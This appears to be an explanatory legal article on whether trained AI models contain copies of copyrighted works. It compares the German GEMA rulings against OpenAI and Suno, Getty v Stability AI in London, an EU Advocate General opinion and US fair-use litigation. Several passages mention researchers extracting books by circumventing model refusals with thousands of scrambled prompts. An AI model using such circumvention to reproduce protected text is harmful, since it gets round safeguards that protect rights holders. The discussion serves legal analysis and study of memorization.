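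Even an author whose book was certainly in the training data may find it difficult to prove that the weights contain a copy. Cooper and colleagues failed to extract *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, whose name is on the case against Meta.

In his 2025 ruling, Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized works but didn't decide whether that made the models copies. When Lemley and Cooper wrote their 2026 article, no US court had decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorized, though courts in Munich and London had ruled on the question and disagreed.

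In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge to rule in its favour against a group of authors. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) reports the company's claim that at most 0.00007 per cent of ChatGPT conversation logs, or seven in ten million, contained text regurgitated from their books, typically a few dozen words. This is useful evidence about what users see, but it has little bearing on whether the weights are a copy. Under section 101, a copy is something from which a machine can reproduce the work, regardless of how often anyone uses it to do so.

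The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has also ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal database. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

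## What have European courts said about copies in a model?

Courts in London and Munich have given opposite answers on whether a model can be a copy of works it was trained on. On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model, was not an infringing copy of photographs belonging to the picture agency Getty Images. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court held that two of OpenAI's language models contained reproductions of German song lyrics.

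The Munich and London rulings contradict each other less than they seem to. The Munich judges had outputs that matched the lyrics, while Getty did not argue in London that the model stored any of its photographs.

EU law also differs from US law in giving authors a right over reproduction itself. In the United States, a copy must be a material object. Under a 2001 EU directive, authors control direct and indirect, temporary and permanent reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), written by an adviser to the EU's highest court in its first case on generative AI, contains this wording. The definition is so broad that a company that wants to keep its model outside it has to argue about what the model contains.

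### Song lyrics in GPT-4

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Helene Fischer's hit "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". ChatGPT output the lyrics largely intact in response to simple prompts, such as a request for the lyrics of a named song. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training.

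OpenAI first argued, much as it had to the US Copyright Office in 2023, that its models do not store particular training texts and that their parameters reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts, and that copyright exceptions covered any remaining copying.

The court rejected all of this. It compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and found the songs too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It therefore concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The court considered it irrelevant that the models held the lyrics only as probability values, because a work can be reproduced in a form that people need technical equipment to perceive.

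This is the argument from length that supports the January 2026 book study, applied to shorter texts. A chorus repeated three times is easier to predict the second and third time, so a song is somewhat weaker evidence than its word count suggests. But a user who types only a title supplies almost none of the words, and general knowledge of German would not lead a model to the verses.

The court's finding covers nine songs with famous lyrics. Models are especially likely to memorize such lyrics because they appear on a great many websites, which gave GEMA good reason to choose them. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how much of GEMA's wider catalogue the models contain.

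For those nine songs, the result doesn't depend much on the theory of copying. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy only where a work is "straightforward to extract", and asking for a song by name is a very straightforward method.

The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs as well as for the copies in the models. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed the system, and the prompts did little to determine the wording of the outputs. The outcome could differ if a user worked hard to extract a text. In the January 2026 study, researchers needed thousands of scrambled instructions to get GPT-4.1 to start reproducing some books, and a German court might well hold such a user responsible for the output. That would not mean the model was free of copies, because a text obtained by circumventing a refusal is equally good evidence of what the weights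 contain.

The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The ruling was not final when the court issued it. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps. Appeals from the Regional Court go to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### When copying counts as data mining

In the EU, the claim that models learn patterns supports two arguments, that models don't hold copies and that training falls within an exception to copyright.

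The exception comes from a 2019 directive, which defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Article 4 allows people to copy works for this purpose, even commercially, if they have lawful access to the works, they keep the copies only as long as the mining requires, and the owner has not opted out.

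The Munich court accepted that the exception can apply to language models. It covers the copies a developer makes when assembling a training collection, converting the files to another format or loading them into a computer's working memory. Those copies are made to prepare for an analysis that doesn't by itself compete with the works.

The court treated memorized lyrics differently because the developer has then reproduced the work as well as extracted information from it. The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy. Lawmakers may not have considered memorization in 2019, but the judges reasoned that extending the exception to cover it would leave songwriters unprotected against a risk that only the developer creates.

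OpenAI can reasonably reply that training is a single procedure. The same adjustments to the weights that teach a model grammar and facts sometimes make it memorize a song, and the developer cannot tell beforehand which texts the model will memorize. If the exception covers training but not the memorization it causes, a developer that follows every rule may still find out years later that its model infringes.

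The reply shows that the ruling is inconvenient for developers, but not that the exception's wording covers a stored song. The definition of data mining isn't limited to patterns, but if the lyrics themselves counted as "information", scanning a book would also be data mining. The time limit is another obstacle, because a memorized song stays in the weights for as long as the company uses the model, and it is difficult to see what analysis still requires it after training.

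Developers also have some control over memorization, since deduplication and the goldfish loss both reduce it. However, the goldfish loss works worst on texts that circulate in many slightly different versions, such as popular lyrics.

If the ruling stands, filtering outputs will not fully solve OpenAI's problem, because the copies the court found would still be in the weights. OpenAI would have to get a licence, train new models without the songs, or try to remove the songs from the old models, though removal is often incomplete.

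### Songs in a music generator

On 31 July 2026, in another case brought by GEMA, the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates complete songs from a written description. The court found that songs from GEMA's repertoire were reproducibly contained in the model. This ruling was not final either.

GEMA relied on audio that the service had generated. When GEMA sued in January 2025, it published examples whose melody, harmony and rhythm largely matched those of famous songs, including Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5".

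Resemblance between songs is harder to assess than a run of identical words. Pop songs share chord sequences and rhythms, so matching chords alone would be weak evidence of copying. A melody that follows the original through verse and chorus is much stronger evidence. The user's prompt also matters. If the user supplied the lyrics, finding them in the output is not evidence that the model stored them, although the tune still has to come from the model.

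The court compared the model with MP3 and JPEG files, as it had in the OpenAI case. An MP3 discards part of a recording and can't be played without software, but it is still a reproduction of the song. So Suno could not escape liability just because its model stores music in an unfamiliar and imperfect form. It is doubtful that compression describes a whole model well, but the court needed the comparison only for this narrower point. The comparison does not show that the model contains any particular song, so GEMA needed the outputs to show that.

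### Why Getty lost in London

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on pictures from the web, including many from Getty Images. Getty sued over the training and the model's outputs, but dropped both copyright claims during the trial in 2025. It had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the UK, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images.

The remaining claim was for secondary infringement. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a company can be liable for importing or dealing in infringing copies made elsewhere if it knows or has reason to believe they are infringing. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

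Getty based its case on that last rule. Training Stable Diffusion had involved copying Getty's photographs. Getty argued that this copying would have been infringement if Stability had done it in the UK, so the resulting model was an infringing copy. On this reading, the model could be an infringing copy even if it contained none of the photographs.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be an electronic file, since otherwise anyone could avoid the rule by offering a download. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy. In an earlier English case, *Sony v Ball* (2004), memory chips were infringing copies only for the short time they held a copied computer game. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had changed in response to Getty's pictures but had never held them, so she rejected the claim.

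Her finding that the model stored none of the works reflects how the parties argued the case and does not extend to image models in general. A claim over one of the several dozen pictures extracted from Stable Diffusion would have raised the question that the Munich court answered.

Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim, because early versions of the model had sometimes put a Getty or iStock watermark on the pictures they generated. The watermarks are also a sign that the model retained something from its training images. A model is likely to encode a watermark that appears on an enormous number of those images, but learning to draw the logo is quite different from storing any of the photographs underneath it.

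Getty appealed the secondary infringement claim, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026. The appeal cannot decide the claim about training, because Getty dropped it at trial. On that point at least, the London law firm Pinsent Masons is right to title its article *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The appeal could change how much memorization matters in the UK. If the judges accept Getty's argument, a model could be an infringing copy without having memorized anything, and an author would only have to show that training it in the UK would have infringed. If they agree with the High Court, authors suing over an imported model will need evidence that it contains their work.

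### The Szpunar opinion

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the final authority on the meaning of EU directives, has not yet ruled on generative AI. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court his opinion in *Like Company v Google* on 3 November 2026. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate, but Patrick Cornelißen, a German technology writer, notes that they often follow such opinions (Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*).

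According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), one of Like Company's Hungarian news websites reported in 2023 that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user later asked Gemini to summarize the article, the chatbot described a special pool, its exact dimensions, and criticism of the plan, none of which was in the article.

Like Company's case is a poor one for deciding whether models contain copies, because Gemini can fetch web pages while it answers a question. The invented pool is not evidence of memorized text either. Like Company also relies on a separate right that protects press publishers against certain online uses of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, called the Hungarian court's reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious.

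Two of the Hungarian court's four questions were about training. Szpunar advises the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer them, according to its press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He considers them hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

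For completeness, Szpunar also discusses training and concludes that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

He also considers the three-step test, an international rule that limits exceptions to copyright. An exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In his view, the test doesn't require a narrower reading of the mining exception.

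The opinion has a section headed "The trained model in itself", within a longer discussion of why training on protected works involves reproducing them. The Court's press release gives only the general conclusion that the exception normally covers training, and does not distinguish between a model that has memorized a work and one that hasn't. That conclusion does not conflict with the Munich rulings. The judges in the OpenAI case also accepted that the exception covers the ordinary copies made for training, but did not apply it to songs that remained in the finished model.

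Szpunar's limits on the exception may matter more to book authors. As Cornelißen summarizes them, a developer may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or circumvent technical protection. On that view, the exception would not cover copying novels from a collection like Books3, whether or not the model memorized any of them. Developers must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may collect from a website, and thinks that even a sentence in the terms of use may be enough if current software reliably interprets it.

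These limits apply to the copying done to train a model, so an author who has opted out can object to the training without proving that the model memorized anything. If an author hasn't opted out and the developer obtained the book lawfully, the author may have no claim in the EU unless the model or its output contains the text. Memorization therefore matters most for works that a developer was otherwise allowed to use.

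Most of the opinion is about chatbot answers based on pages the system has just retrieved. Anyone may repeat the facts in a news article. But the Court of Justice of the European Union explains that, in Szpunar's view, an answer can infringe the publisher's right if it recognizably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against it. A publisher may also have a claim if the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall.

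Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as bad news for the company. That is fair about Gemini's answers, but Szpunar largely agreed with Google on training. He also thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe, according to Rijo.

If the Court follows his advice and declines the questions on training, it will not need to decide whether a model can be a copy. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship, predicted this before the opinion appeared, though it called the argument that a model may be a copy reasonable. The question could return to the Court in a more suitable case. For example, a German appeal court hearing a dispute about memorized songs could ask whether weights that reproduce a work fall under the reproduction right and whether the mining exception covers them.

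### Law, evidence and technology

| Case | Evidence about the model | Legal question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | Simple prompts produced the lyrics of nine songs | Are the lyrics reproduced in the model, and does the mining exception apply? | Reproduction, outside the exception |
| *GEMA v Suno* | Generated audio resembled well-known songs | Are the songs reproduced in the model? | Reproduction |
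| *Getty v Stability AI* | Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs | Is an imported model an infringing copy if it holds no copies? | No |
| *Like Company v Google* | Nothing showed that the articles were used in training | Does training infringe the press publishers' right? | Adviser would decline to answer |

The Munich and London rulings differ mostly because the courts had different evidence. If the High Court had considered Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book from a prompt of a few characters, a judge could have applied the Getty test unchanged and reached the Munich result. British law defines copying to include "storing the work in any medium by electronic means", which is nearly as broad as the EU wording, and the High Court had already accepted that a file can be an infringing copy.

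If GEMA had offered no outputs as evidence and argued only that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, the Munich court would have had no basis for finding the lyrics in the model. It could have considered only the copies made for training, most of which it considers lawful.

The law accounts for some of the difference. Getty had to make its unusual argument because British copyright law doesn't apply to training abroad, which left only the imported model to sue over. Although the developer won the British case, British law is stricter on text and data mining. The UK permits it only for non-commercial research, so a company that trained a commercial model there could not rely on the exception that protects much of the training in the EU.

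The judges also described the technology differently. The London court described the weights as the product of patterns and features that the model had learned, while the Munich court said the parameters could hold a complete song. Both descriptions can be true of the same model, because a model memorizes some works and not others, and each court described the works in front of it. Lawyers may quote either description as if it applied to every model and every work.

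Courts are most likely to disagree about the technology itself when a model reproduces a text only occasionally. The Munich judges had lyrics that the model produced on request, and the London judge had no copies at all, so neither court had to consider a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts. The Munich court's phrase "reproducibly contained" suggests that a model must reproduce the text with some reliability, but the court didn't have to say how much.

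## What does memorization change in US lawsuits?

If a US court held that a model's weights contain a copy of a novel, the company could still argue fair use. A judge decides this by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Memorization can affect this analysis, but it doesn't decide the result. In June 2025, Anthropic won a ruling that training was fair use, even though the judge assumed its models had memorized the plaintiffs' books. In September 2026, a legal research company lost its fair use defence over a search tool that was not a generative model.

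### Purpose, amount and market

The purpose factor favours a "transformative" use, which has a new purpose or character and does not simply replace the original. In a September 2026 brief against a group of authors, OpenAI (2026) argues that the authors wrote their books for people to read, whereas it used them to derive general patterns of language. It says that a model "does not store any particular excerpt" during training. Three pages later, it concedes that a model may encode a passage it is trained on hundreds of times, because training does not distinguish a common idiom from a popular copyrighted text.

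Memorization is a weak argument on this factor, because a company's reason for training a model stays the same if the model also memorizes some books. At a hearing in May 2025, lawyers for the authors suing Anthropic argued that training compresses books into the model, and that this "confirms that there's no actual transformative use" (quoted in Sag). That conclusion doesn't follow, because the same training that lets a model recite a novel also lets it translate a letter or debug a program.

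Courts also ask whether the copying was reasonably necessary for the new purpose, and memorization could hurt a developer on this question. Experiments with deduplication and the goldfish loss suggest that developers can prevent much memorization with little loss in a model's abilities. A company might therefore justify copying a book to train a model but struggle to justify leaving the text in the weights.

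Developers usually admit to copying whole works, which normally counts against fair use, but courts accept it when the purpose requires it. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court for New York allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool. The court cared more about how much the public could read than how much Google had copied. Google displayed three-line snippets, which the plaintiffs' experts could combine to recover 16 per cent of a book.

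OpenAI argues that its models reveal far less than that. The authors' expert sent them more than 5.3 million prompts, and the longest passage he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 0.6 per cent of the novel. In a parallel case brought by news organizations, experts for three of the plaintiffs used over 250 million prompts and recovered text from less than 2.6 per cent of those plaintiffs' works, according to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). On average, they recovered under 4.4 per cent of each work from which they recovered any text.

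Google could not make the same comparison for every book. In the January 2026 study, Gemini produced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, nearly five times the share that the experts recovered from Google's snippets.

The market factor depends mainly on whether the copying gives people a substitute for the original. Few readers would bother to extract a whole novel. Substitution is more likely for short works, because a chatbot can output a whole song lyric or news article in one reply.

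### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and called it "quintessentially" transformative. The authors who sued had not alleged that any infringing text got past Anthropic's filters.

Alsup ruled against Anthropic over the pirated books it had collected for a permanent library, which he treated as a separate use from training. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. The payment resulted from how Anthropic had acquired and kept the books, not from how much of them Claude could recite, though it is sometimes cited as the price of training on books without permission.

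The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but their own expert evidence gave this little support. It showed the models producing no more than 50 tokens of any book. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books or gain meaningful access to them.

Chhabria was much more concerned that AI companies would flood the market with competing books. He wrote that training on copyrighted works "often will dramatically undermine the market" for them. Meta won because these plaintiffs offered too little evidence of such harm. An author who makes this argument doesn't need to prove memorization, because a new romance novel can take sales from an old one without copying a sentence of it.

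### Would the later extractions have changed the rulings?

The January 2026 study would probably not have changed the result in *Bartz*. Alsup had already assumed that the models had memorized the plaintiffs' books. Proof that Claude had output those books might have mattered, but the study extracted books by other authors, such as J.K. Rowling's *Harry Potter*, and only after getting around Claude's refusals. Rowling could cite the study in a lawsuit of her own, but it would not help Andrea Bartz prove that Claude had output her novel.

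The later evidence on Llama is more relevant to *Kadrey*, though it helps only some of the plaintiffs. Cooper and colleagues recovered almost nothing from Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* or David Henry Hwang's *M. Butterfly*. But The Atlantic reported that Llama 3.1 70B had produced more than 10,000 words of "The Case for Reparations" by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff, who reprinted the essay in *We Were Eight Years in Power*. That is more than 200 times the 50-token maximum Chhabria relied on.

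With that evidence, Coates might have persuaded Chhabria that his claim needed a trial. He would still have had to show that people were likely to use Llama instead of buying his book. The result would not have helped Kadrey or Hwang, or changed Chhabria's view of the purpose of training.

### Who is responsible for extracted text?

In February 2024, OpenAI responded to the *New York Times* lawsuit by accusing the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT. It said the *Times* had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get "highly anomalous results", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). The newspaper's lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that it was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence" of copying, CoinGeek reported. The two sides were still disputing the method two years later, when OpenAI asked a judge for the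 prompts behind the newspaper's main exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

Crosby has the better argument about what the models contain. A prompt can draw out a long article only if the model holds the article in some form or the prompt includes the missing text. Repeated attempts allow for some luck, but even 5.3 million attempts could not produce 1,899 words of George R.R. Martin by luck alone.

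Unusual prompts are more relevant to who made the copy that appears on the screen. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, the 2008 case about a cable company's equipment, the appeals court also held that customers who pressed "record" made the recordings, not the company. OpenAI could similarly argue that a user who works hard to extract an article is responsible for the copy. That argument would be weaker if ChatGPT reproduced a protected passage in response to an ordinary question, because the user never chose to copy anything. It would not help against a claim that the weights themselves are a copy, since OpenAI trained the model.

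The prompts also matter when judging the effect on the market, because a publisher is unlikely to lose many readers to a method that only a paid expert would use. Sag therefore argues that fair use depends on memorization that "finds its way into production", not on memorization in the abstract. He filed a brief supporting fair use in the New York litigation, but his view fits the 2015 Google ruling well.

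It fits open-weight models like Llama less well, because users receive the weights themselves. If the weights are a copy, Meta is distributing that copy even if most users never see the text.

### What reaches ordinary users

OpenAI's best evidence is its expert's search of a sample of 20 million real ChatGPT conversations, which found 14 instances of verbatim or nearly verbatim text from the authors' books. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. A similar search for the news organizations' articles found 24 instances.

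Filters might explain such low numbers. In March 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The authors' side later found 31 instances in 108 million conversations. That total equals the 20 million plus the 88 million, so the search probably covered the older logs. If it did, ChatGPT seldom reproduced text from these books even without the filter.

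These counts cover only the works in the lawsuits, including 212 books in the authors' case, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT outputs copyrighted text in general. The parties also disagree about whether the record is complete. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the *Times* and 16 other media organizations had accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked the court to punish it.

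### The motions in New York

OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and the news organizations asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment on 4 September 2026, according to PPC Land. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, available when the important facts are not in dispute. The authors filed their own motion at about the same time.

Memorization plays a small part in the authors' legal argument. The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026) quotes an OpenAI presentation saying that the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate" their training text. But the memorandum's main arguments are that OpenAI downloaded pirated books, that its models produce competing works, and that it could have bought licences.

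This choice makes sense for authors who want to represent a large class, because piracy and competition may affect thousands of books in much the same way. Memorization varies so much from book to book that they might have to prove it for each one.

The news organizations also argue that OpenAI copied articles whole and used them for the same purpose as the originals, to deliver news. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes their 76-page reply of 23 October, in which they make this argument and add that OpenAI's and Microsoft's own experts admitted the models didn't need news articles to generalize. If that is right, it undermines the companies' claim that copying the articles was necessary, whether or not the models memorized them.

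OpenAI has published excerpts from 20 outside briefs that support fair use, including one from the US government. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the company left out the Wikimedia Foundation's brief, which supports neither side. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, thinks that training was probably fair use but that reproducing freshly retrieved web pages in answers probably is not. Stein had not ruled on the motions by 2 November.

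The January 2026 book study is not among the authorities listed in OpenAI's two briefs, the authors' motion or a supporting brief from the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners. Experts may still have used it in reports that remain under seal. However, it would give the authors little direct help, because it tested GPT-4.1, while their case concerns seven models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and it recovered hardly any of *A Game of Thrones*. The study by Liu and colleagues may help them more because it included GPT-4o, though the model reproduced long stretches of books only after further training.

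A win for OpenAI on training would not necessarily end the cases. Lemley and Cooper note that Stein refused in 2025 to dismiss claims that some outputs were too similar to the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI says that a claim about a particular output would need a separate analysis.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The Third Circuit was the first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use, and it decided against the developer, Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, which summarize the points of law in court opinions, from Thomson Reuters' rival product, Westlaw. On 29 September 2026, the court upheld a ruling for Thomson Reuters (Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026).

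Ross Intelligence lost to Thomson Reuters in the trial court, although the case involved no dispute about regurgitation. The question on appeal, listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, describes Ross's tool as producing "only non-infringing outputs". According to Lemley and Cooper, the trial judge rejected fair use mainly because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. A developer can therefore lose because of what it copied and why, even if users never see the copied text.

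It is uncertain how far the ruling applies to language models. The Third Circuit distinguished the case from generative AI disputes and called it an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*). Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, observes that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the larger lawsuits, and that Ross competed more directly with the company it copied from.

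The ruling doesn't bind Stein, whose court is in a different circuit. Authors Alliance, which supports fair use for AI training, thinks the ruling was wrong, while the Copyright Alliance cites it against OpenAI. It probably helps the news organizations more than the novelists, because a chatbot that answers questions about current events competes more directly with newspapers than with novels.

### Damages and destruction

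The *Times* lawsuit seeks "billions of dollars" and the destruction of OpenAI's models and training data, according to CJR's *The Times sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that isn’t the whole story* (2024). Memorization could affect both remedies.

Copyright owners can often claim statutory damages instead of proving their losses. These damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Owners receive one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. If training on an article was unlawful, proving that the model also memorized the article would not earn its owner a second award.

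Memorization matters far more if training was fair use, because the owners might then recover damages only for works that the model contains or has output. The news organizations are suing over 10.8 million works, so the minimum award for all of them would be

$$10{,}800{,}000 \times 750 = 8.1\ \text{billion dollars}$$

If they could recover only for the 2.6 per cent of works from which experts extracted some text, the minimum would be about 210 million dollars. This estimate is generous because 2.6 per cent is an upper limit from three of the plaintiffs, and some of the passages may be too short to infringe. Both totals assume that each article is a separate work, as the publishers argue. The Copyright Act treats a compilation as one work, so the totals would be much smaller if the court treated each newspaper issue as one work.

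The Act also allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies. If the weights are an infringing copy, the order could cover the model. Even if the weights aren't a copy, the order could perhaps still cover the model, because the Act extends this power to articles "by means of which such copies" may be reproduced. Congress was thinking of printing plates and master tapes, but a model that reliably outputs a novel arguably serves the same function.

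Judges don't have to order a model destroyed, and a judge might reasonably hesitate to destroy one that has many lawful uses because it memorized a few books. The judge could instead require the company to improve its filters or try to remove the text from the model, though neither would fully solve the problem. The seven models in the authors' case came out between 2020 and 2024, so destroying them might hurt OpenAI less than a large damages award.

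An order to delete a model might come too late if the model is open-weight. A court could make Meta delete its copies of Llama 3.1 70B, but many other people have already downloaded the weights.
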